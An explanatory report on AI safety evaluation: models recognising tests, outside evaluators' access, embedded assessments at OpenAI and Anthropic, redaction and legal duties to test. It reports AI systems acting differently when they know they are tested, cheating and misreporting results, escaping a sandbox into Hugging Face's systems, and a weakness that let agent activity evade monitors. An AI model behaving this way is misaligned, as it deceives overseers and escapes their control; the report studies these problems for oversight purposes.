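A model that cheats on a test usually looks more capable than it is. In a test for dangerous abilities, that error is on the side of caution, although a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules too. The opposite error, where a model looks safer in the test than it will be in use, is a bigger risk to a release decision.

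### Models that recognise tests

A model might look safer because it can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. Each model read records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. The main score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

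These figures show what models can do when asked directly. They do not show how often models think about the question unprompted, or what they do about it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing by the British institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. It disclosed this awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who counts how often a model mentions being tested could therefore wrongly conclude that awareness is falling.

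More realistic tests might help, but realism is hard to achieve. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent in a closed test environment, where it worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures.

The evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports on a study in which Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, used fictional scenarios that threatened a model's goals or continued operation. Claude 4.5 Opus had an awareness score of nearly 80%, compared with 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to the article, the score covers both recognition and changed behaviour, so it isn't comparable with the other rates here.

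Experiments that tell a model it is being tested are more informative. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that the bias fell in almost all models when they were told that the prompt was designed to test their behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that a similar line cut Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. That result comes from a single artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

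In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions.

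These findings may be compatible. The notes in the other two experiments mentioned that behaviour was being measured, which hints at the test's purpose. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, a model's guess about what the testers want matters more than its awareness of being tested. Their result is reassuring in one respect, since their tests made the models look worse than they were. But a regulator can't assume that tests will always err in that direction.

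### What this does to a regulator's confidence

In the earlier example, a test caught 80 of 100 dangerous models. Suppose that dangerous models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do. The test would then catch only 16. Of the 984 models that pass, 84 would be dangerous, or about 8.5%, which is only slightly better than the 10% expected without a test. This is a worst case, because models that recognise a test often behave no differently. But a regulator who sees only that a model passed cannot tell which case applies.

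Some evaluators have lost confidence in particular results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model's outputs referred so often to being tested. Apollo Research (2026) wrote that a model's awareness of being tested "undermines the evidentiary basis for evaluations" and becomes harder to detect as models improve.

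*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published by AISI in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts from developers, government, NGOs and universities. The experts disagreed about whether "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, give meaningful evidence. AISI noted that the answer affects how far a release decision can rely on such tests.

Better test results can now be ambiguous. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training could explain this, but METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults than GPT-5.6 Sol might have learned to hide them. Sol's open misbehaviour had somewhat reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. peralice at first found Fable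 5.2 almost unbelievably honest, but a closer look showed that some of its solutions used different numbers from the ones it had reported.

A regulator can ask for more evidence than a passing result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing an awareness score beside each safety result, so that readers know how easily models can recognise the test. Seeing the model's written reasoning would also help, although AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there. Neither would restore full confidence in a pass, but both would help a regulator judge how strong it is.

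### Whether evaluators make development look legitimate

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that METR, Apollo Research and the British institute do harm even when their tests are sound, because these organisations make AI development look supervised but have no power to stop it.

The evaluator Apollo Research published an account of how its work would reduce risk, which assumed that regulations would require outside audits and action after a worrying result. The essay replies that no such regulations exist and that, as far as its author knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, delay or restrict a model. Companies also decide what access evaluators get, which discourages criticism.

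The author also thinks that if experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could cause human extinction, its developers should bear the burden of proving that it won't. Testing for dangerous abilities reverses this burden, because development continues until somebody finds a danger. The British institute has written that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", so the public has no guarantee of safety while development continues.

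Readers who replied to the essay made several objections:

- Regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York. One reader believed that evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed.
- A law that restricts AI companies needs somebody able to check compliance. If competent evaluators already exist, legislators only have to make cooperation compulsory.
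- The public usually has to persuade legislators before an industry carries any burden of proof. American drug companies had to prove that their products worked only after 1962, when a disaster had caused an outcry and earlier laws had prepared the way.

The first reply refutes the claim that there is no regulation, at least in the EU, but its rebuttal is weaker for the United States and Britain, where testing remains voluntary. The essay and the replies also disagree about whether evaluators have drawn effort away from regulation or made regulation easier, and neither side offers much evidence beyond personal experience.

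Companies do sometimes hold models back because of test results. The Next Web reports that Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public in 2026 after its own research showed that models could get around containment measures. But the company made that choice itself, so the example doesn't rebut the complaint that outsiders have no power.

METR stated in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. In its 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It added that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. METR has therefore not overstated its role, but a company or journalist can still describe a model as "independently tested" without mentioning these limits.

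The complaint about the burden of proof is strong, but it does not require an end to evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart would put the burden on developers and still use tests. Under their proposal, unlike in current practice, development stops when the evidence is inadequate, even if no one has found a danger.

Leicht makes a milder criticism in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. He argues that leading developers have used somewhat frightening test results to their own advantage, since an alarming ability is also an impressive one. The public may get used to such results, and policymakers may begin to suspect evaluators of helping with publicity. He doesn't put all the blame on evaluators, but he thinks they are best placed to change this.

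### The case for imperfect tests

Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, accepts most of the technical criticism of AI evaluations. Scores vary with the settings, models may have seen the questions, and it is often unclear whether a score of 90% is excellent or merely good. He warns against both trusting evaluations and ignoring them. Without tests, policymakers would still make decisions, based on impressions or on arguments that industry can regulate itself. Some people who ignored test results kept insisting that AI could not do things it was already doing.

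Manheim argues, though, that a test result can support a release decision only if readers know what the evaluators did and what the result implies, and if someone is prepared to act on it. Published results often leave out test settings, so readers can't tell exactly what the evaluators did. Safety policies and new laws are slowly making it more likely that someone will be prepared to act on a result.

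His argument is strongest when a model fails a test. Even if a test catches only 16 of 100 dangerous models, the developer can fix those 16 or hold them back. The argument is weaker when a model passes, because someone may drop a precaution because of the pass. A mistaken pass does little extra harm if the company would have released the model anyway, but an unreliable test could be worse than no test if a regulator accepts the pass instead of demanding stronger safeguards.

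Barnett and Thiergart also think evaluators should probably keep testing when they can't justify their assumptions, so they agree with Manheim that tests are worth running. The remaining dispute is whether a developer may cite a clean result as a reason to release a model.

### A record of predictions and incidents

The best evidence on this question would be a record of how well past test results predicted models' behaviour after release. Before each release, evaluators would record how often they expected the model to do certain things, such as ignore a restriction or help with an attack. Afterwards, someone would count how often it did them and measure how much people had used it. If better test results reliably went with fewer incidents, developers would have good grounds for relying on a pass. The case for release would have to depend on something else, such as monitoring and the ability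 to withdraw a model quickly, if the results bore little relation to the incidents.

Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is a start, but it covers six models and one kind of behaviour. OpenAI says it is beginning to track the gap directly. The company holds the data on real use, and outsiders would need similar data to check the comparison. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a British government post about using AI to defend public services against hackers, also acknowledges that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real-world effects.

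The record would be hard to interpret even with full access. If a developer holds a model back, nobody can observe how it would have behaved after release. A released model that looked dangerous in tests may cause no incidents because its developer added safeguards, which would make an accurate test look like a false alarm. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by training models to hide an ability and counting how often testers find it. AISI has used an exercise of this kind to compare ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. Such an exercise gives a direct estimate of how many dangerous models a test would catch, though a model trained to hide an ability may behave differently from one that learned to do so by itself.

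A record of past releases would be almost useless for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Even if each release carried a 26% chance of disaster, there would be about a 5% chance of ten releases in a row without one (0.74¹⁰). Evaluators would have to study near misses and smaller failures instead, and assume that these have the same causes as the disasters they are trying to prevent.

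## Who should test models, and on whose terms

A company that builds a model also holds its training records and usage logs, so outsiders can usually examine the model only as closely as the company allows. People in the field disagree about how much outside testers should be allowed to see, who should pay them and who should make the final decision on what they publish, but hardly anyone objects to outside testing itself.

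### Three levels of access

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a question once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Some evaluators can see a model's log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text, so they could calculate the chance of the answer without waiting for it to appear.

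*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only put questions to the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as log-probabilities, and the ability to train the model further. White-box access gives a full view of what happens inside the model as it runs. The paper defines three access levels (AL) by combining these kinds of access with two other things evaluators need, information and time.

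| Level | What evaluators get | What they can find out | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions to versions with and without safeguards, the chain of thought, basic facts about training, at least 20 working days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of dangerous abilities | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also further training, log-probabilities, the responses of safety filters and a detailed account of the company's own test methods | Abilities that ordinary prompts miss, with more precise estimates | A large jump in ability |
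| AL3 | Also the model's internals, a breakdown of its training data, full internal test reports and more than 20 working days | Hidden behaviour, deliberate underperformance and errors in the company's claims | A release that depends on the result |

Further training matters because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. If a little extra training removes the refusals, evaluators learn what someone who stole the model, or a determined customer, could get from it.

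One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. Some backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, are very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for evaluators who know exactly what went into the training data. Access to the internals is also of little use to an evaluator with only three days, the time Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. In 2025 Apollo and the British institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

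Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found no case of a company giving outsiders white-box access to a closed model, though they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements. They match their access levels to the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They think frontier developers could offer access level 2 (AL2) today.

### What companies say access costs

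Companies worry most about theft. A skilled evaluator can work out details of a model's size and design from its log-probabilities, and might recover some of its weights with deeper access. A dishonest evaluator, or someone who breaks into an honest evaluator's network, could use a version without safeguards to help carry out an attack. People who test models for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

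Giving evaluators access also takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A longer test can delay the release, and the company may change the model in the meantime, so that the evaluators' version differs from the one customers get.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. Evaluators can examine a model through accounts that expire automatically while its weights stay on the company's servers, and confidentiality agreements can cover the remaining risks. These measures reduce the danger of a leak but add to the staffing problem, because they need people to run them.

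The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has described how its member companies use outside assessors. Some check the company's own work by repeating a test or reviewing the reasoning from the results to a claim of safety. Others apply their own methods or try to break the safeguards. A third group supplies expertise the company lacks, for example by designing biology tests for the company's staff to run. This last kind of work is useful, but it is closer to a company testing its own model with outside help than to an independent check. The Forum also accepts open-ended assessments by a company's own employees if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests.

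OpenAI has used all three kinds. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, the company reported giving outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch. OpenAI has also written that it lets outside teams apply their own methods in open-ended testing.

Under the Forum's principles, assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should first show that they can protect it. A secret is more likely to leak when more people hold it, but the rule works only if the company knows in advance what an assessor will need, and unexpected results often change those needs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting the burden of justification on the company instead when evaluators work inside it. They should get any information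 they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them.

### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, especially their test questions, which the British institute asked companies not to record. A company can copy any questions the evaluator sends to its servers, but if it sends the model to the evaluator instead, the evaluator can copy the model.

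Engineers have a partial solution called a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents neither the evaluator nor the company can read. The model and the questions go in, and only the result comes out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think such tools must become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. Until then, evaluators and companies mostly have to trust each other's promises.

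Bringing evaluators into the company's offices protects the company's secrets better than it protects the evaluators'. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that visitors use devices managed by the company, which could also log their activity and screen what they take away. But a log that shows an evaluator isn't stealing code also shows which tests the evaluator ran. The European Commission can require a company to switch off such logging during an investigation, whereas a private evaluator has to negotiate to have it switched off.

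### Choosing public or private testers

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for guidance in nine auditing regimes, most of them American, in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. They derived a method with three steps:

1. Judge how critical the test is. It is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risk is poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to check or the information is sensitive.
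2. Find out who has the staff, expertise and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them.
3. Assign the design of the test, the collection of evidence and the judgement of that evidence, which need not all go to the same body.

In the industries studied, the state did more of the checking where the stakes were higher. Public authorities are heavily involved at every stage of certifying an aircraft. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state only supervises the auditors.

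Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is critical because the victims might never have used the model. Nobody knows exactly how well a score on virology questions predicts real danger, so a proper check may require trials with human participants, such as RAND's. The test questions may also contain dangerous or classified knowledge.

The resources needed to test models are split among different organizations. SecureBio has specialists and question sets, governments have secret information about weapons, and the developer has the model. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a public body would not have hundreds of models to test.

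Under this method, a public body would write the most sensitive tests, run those that require access to a model's internals or to a version without safeguards, and judge the results. A nonprofit such as SecureBio could write and run the ordinary question sets. The developer would contribute its own findings but would not decide whether they were good enough. For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI set the biology thresholds and decided what the results meant. Even the industry's position supports a role for the state here, since the Frontier Model Forum says outside testing is particularly helpful in classified areas where companies may lack data or expertise.

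Stein and colleagues would have private evaluators, under public oversight, do most black-box testing and audit companies' security and management. They assumed that a regime is effective when the auditor's strengths fit the risk, and did not measure how well the nine regimes worked. Their method therefore describes how established industries divide the work but does not prove that the division is right. They estimate that the state might need hundreds of auditing staff in a large jurisdiction, and a public body such as the British institute still depends on companies' consent for access.

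Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put more faith in private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for technical skill. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much confidence an audit justifies, from level 1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to level 4, where the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They consider level 1 the best current practice and level 2 a near-term goal for the leading developers, while nobody yet knows how to carry out levels 3 and 4.

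The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, all of which could gain work from such a system. These authors know the practical obstacles well, but they are not neutral about whether more auditing is needed.

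### Evaluators move into the companies

Before 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a model may do harm while the company is still using it internally. A test of the finished product could not have caught an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal test escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

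In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the company, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe two early trials. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought that nobody without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have noticed this weakness.

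The second trial was less satisfactory. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised them employee-like access as well. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, though bank examiners work for the state and banks must admit them.

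In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and some of the assessors have published their own accounts.

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months.
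- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

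Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and it closely resembles what the Frontier Model Forum describes as lending expertise. It may well make models safer, but it doesn't count as an independent check in the way the other three might.

### Redaction, delay and veto

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares these terms with the recommendations Charnock, Williams and colleagues made two months earlier.

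| Question | Recommendation | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Continuously | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Who decides on further access? | The company must give a specific reason to refuse | OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
| What can the company redact? | Sensitive information, narrowly defined | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
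| What about models used only inside the company? | They are a central subject of the assessment | Transluce can study at least one but cannot publish results about it |
| Where do unresolved concerns go? | To the board or another oversight body | To OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, and the committee will receive an unredacted copy. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both Transluce and Apollo can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

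*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include a period for fixing problems before publication. Security researchers have long followed a similar custom, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The argument for delay is weaker for findings that attackers can't use, such as evidence that a model misleads its users, since customers would want to know that at once.

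Neither evaluator says that OpenAI can block a whole report, but two of the terms work like partial vetoes. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI won't confirm something. Conversations with staff are among the main advantages of working on site, so this rule restricts evidence that a remote evaluator could not have obtained. Because of Transluce's restriction on internal models, the public will see none of its results on harm from internal use, although such harm was a leading argument for embedding evaluators.

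Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's description of its access supports that criticism.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest test of embedding so far. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI helps build better AI, a developer's models may improve faster than its safeguards.

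From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This came to about 27 person-weeks of work, compared with three in the March trial. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. METR had less access for its earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, where its evidence included five passages removed from a public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

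METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

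Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

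Anthropic's reason is serious, because if the redacted evidence describes methods that speed up AI research, publishing it could spread the acceleration that worried METR. But competitors would also value those methods, so Anthropic would have had a commercial reason to hide them even if they posed no danger. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. Readers also lose more than usual, because much of the redacted evidence, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have reached different conclusions.

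METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR could state that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except in cases the report noted. Redaction therefore depends heavily on the subject, and research methods may be the hardest subject to be open about.

The visit also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but put the speed-up at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. From figures in the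 private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. The timing does not show that METR's review changed Anthropic's mind.

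News coverage simplified the result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the finding was only about well-specified tasks. Because so much of the evidence was missing, other researchers had little they could use to refine or correct the headline.

### Knowledge and dependence

The strongest argument for embedding, supported by METR's experience, is that evaluators on site can compare a company's claims with its practice. They can interview the engineers who run a monitoring system, look at its records and ask for more when they find inconsistencies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that a copy of the system made for remote testing may not match the real one, and that internal systems change constantly. Evaluators who already know a company can also investigate an incident faster, since the contracts and accounts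 are in place.

Companies have reasons to be nervous about letting in outside evaluators. Evaluators may overhear things outside their remit, and employees may tell them about worries they have not raised with managers. Evaluators' notes could also end up in court. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a secretive rival can avoid all these risks by declining to be assessed.

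Most of the remedies they discuss are sensible, such as letting the company correct factual errors and publish a reply. The exception is an exit clause that could allow a developer to withdraw before the evaluators publish. A company that could leave after seeing a bad draft would effectively have a veto, and evaluators who knew this might soften the draft to keep the company from leaving.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) oppose treating embedded assessors as the normal kind of independent evaluator. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper on licensed expert bodies that check whether AI systems meet set criteria, they argue that this exposes the field to capture, because evaluators come to serve the purposes of the industry they are checking. They also argue that outside evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few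 firms, because companies control its terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them.

They also think embedding focuses attention in the wrong place. The same model may draft emails for one customer and screen job applicants for another, and only the second use may need an independent check. An evaluator at the developer's offices can't easily examine either. This is a good argument for testing elsewhere too, but not against embedding evaluators to examine risks that arise inside the company, such as the Hugging Face incident. Some of the authors work for organisations that could benefit from a broader market for evaluation.

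So far there is no documented case of an embedded evaluator softening a finding to please its host. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement about a threshold, which is some evidence of independence. But the practice is less than a year old, and readers would be unlikely to notice a softened report. Evaluators have an incentive to soften findings even when the host doesn't pay them. Transluce hopes for broader access to OpenAI in 2027, but the details are not final, so it could miss out if the relationship sours. Any evaluator whose work depends on being invited back has a similar incentive.

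Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on companies' decisions. Evaluators can publicise a lack of access or resources by reporting what they asked for and did not get, but they have much less influence over whether companies act on their findings.

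### Who pays and who appoints

METR and Transluce both declined payment for their work inside the companies, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. This arrangement seems unlikely to support a whole profession, because nonprofits that refuse companies' money need other funders and commercial auditors need paying clients. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outside assessment cannot reach the necessary depth and scale without a clear economic model.

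Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. They would also standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, make people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. Stein and colleagues suggest a mixture of public money and industry fees. Kalkar and colleagues want a fund to separate those who pay from those who evaluate.

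Good evidence from outside AI shows that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid. The research on auditors' independence that Stein and colleagues cite includes an experiment published by Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Factory pollution is far easier to measure than a model's intentions, but auditors paid by the factories had much the same conflict of interest as evaluators paid by AI developers.

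A similar trial could settle much of the dispute about embedding. A body that companies do not control would choose evaluators for some assessments and pay them from a common fund, while companies continued to invite evaluators for others. Researchers could then compare how often each group criticised its host, how much access it received and how much of its evidence became public. If the two groups reached similar conclusions about similar systems, fears that invited evaluators depend too much on companies would look exaggerated. If the independently chosen evaluators found more problems, the likely reason would be that companies had chosen the other group. Companies would have to admit evaluators they had not chosen, which they might not do unless the law required it.

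Redactions need a separate check, because even an evaluator with secure funding may have to leave out its best evidence. Someone with no stake in the report, such as a public official or another evaluator, could read the full version and say whether each removal was necessary. The board committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings could do part of this job, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's redactions in November would have been a good first case for such an outside reader.

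## Whether testing should be required by law

When testing is voluntary, a company can stop inviting outside evaluators. The European Union and China require some form of assessment, while the US federal government relies on a voluntary framework. Supporters of mandatory testing think companies will neglect tests they are not required to run. Opponents worry that the law would lock in poor tests.

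### The case for a duty

Suppose two companies finish rival models on the same day. One gives outside evaluators 20 working days to test its model before release, while the other releases immediately and gets a four-week head start in winning customers. If the first company expects this, it has a reason to cut its testing short, even if both companies would prefer to test properly. A law that requires both to run the same tests removes the advantage of skipping them, provided that somebody checks that the companies comply. Participants in the 2023 expert workshop raised this problem when they said that a company might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did too.

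Companies also drop tests when their priorities change. Environmental reporting, for example, fell between 2022 and 2025. A model designer described this habit to Reuel and colleagues, saying that companies often run evaluations only for commercial reasons or "if regulation forces us." A legal duty to test protects against this only for the tests it covers.

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argue that outside tests should be compulsory because a company that tests its own model can steer the result. EU law already requires independent checks of medical devices and machines, and they ask why AI models should be exempt "if syringes and boilers" are not. The comparison supports independent testing, but boiler inspectors know far more about what makes a boiler safe than evaluators know about what makes a model safe.

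Soder and Oueslati also think compulsory tests would help small businesses. A car manufacturer can demand safety certificates from its suppliers, whereas a start-up that builds a product on a large company's model usually has to accept whatever information the company offers. An independent test would give the start-up information about the model that it could rely on.

### The case against

Many people who want better testing doubt that the methods are ready for legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, supported outside testing but noted the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) noted that one benchmark gave noisy results over ten identical runs. It favoured standards but warned that rigid ones could do harm,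 because models and methods change so quickly.

If a law requires every model to pass a named benchmark, models can pass without being any safer once the questions have leaked into training data. Staff would still have to run the benchmark, which takes time away from better tests, and the company could truthfully tell customers that its model passed the legal test. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker objection to a general duty to use the best current methods. However, a general duty makes it harder for a company to know when it has done enough, and easier for it to choose a lenient test. Paskov and colleagues proposed a permanent group of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date.

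Cost is the other common objection. ACT (2024), a trade group, told the EU that its rules should stay flexible and avoid unnecessary burdens, particularly on small and medium-sized firms. A €1 million test would add 0.1% to a €1 billion training budget but 10% to a €10 million one. Soder and Oueslati reply that the cost is minimal for the few companies that spend millions or billions on training, and that a larger market for evaluation would make outside expertise cheaper for small developers. Whether small firms have to pay for testing depends mostly on which models the law covers.

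A legal duty to test could also make companies less willing to look for problems. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that some companies already avoid testing so that nobody can hold them to account for what they find. Even if the law stops companies from skipping tests, it can't easily make them search thoroughly for evidence that a regulator might later use against them.

### Which models the EU covers

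Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, with a partial exemption for free open-source models. Article 55 adds evaluation and other duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

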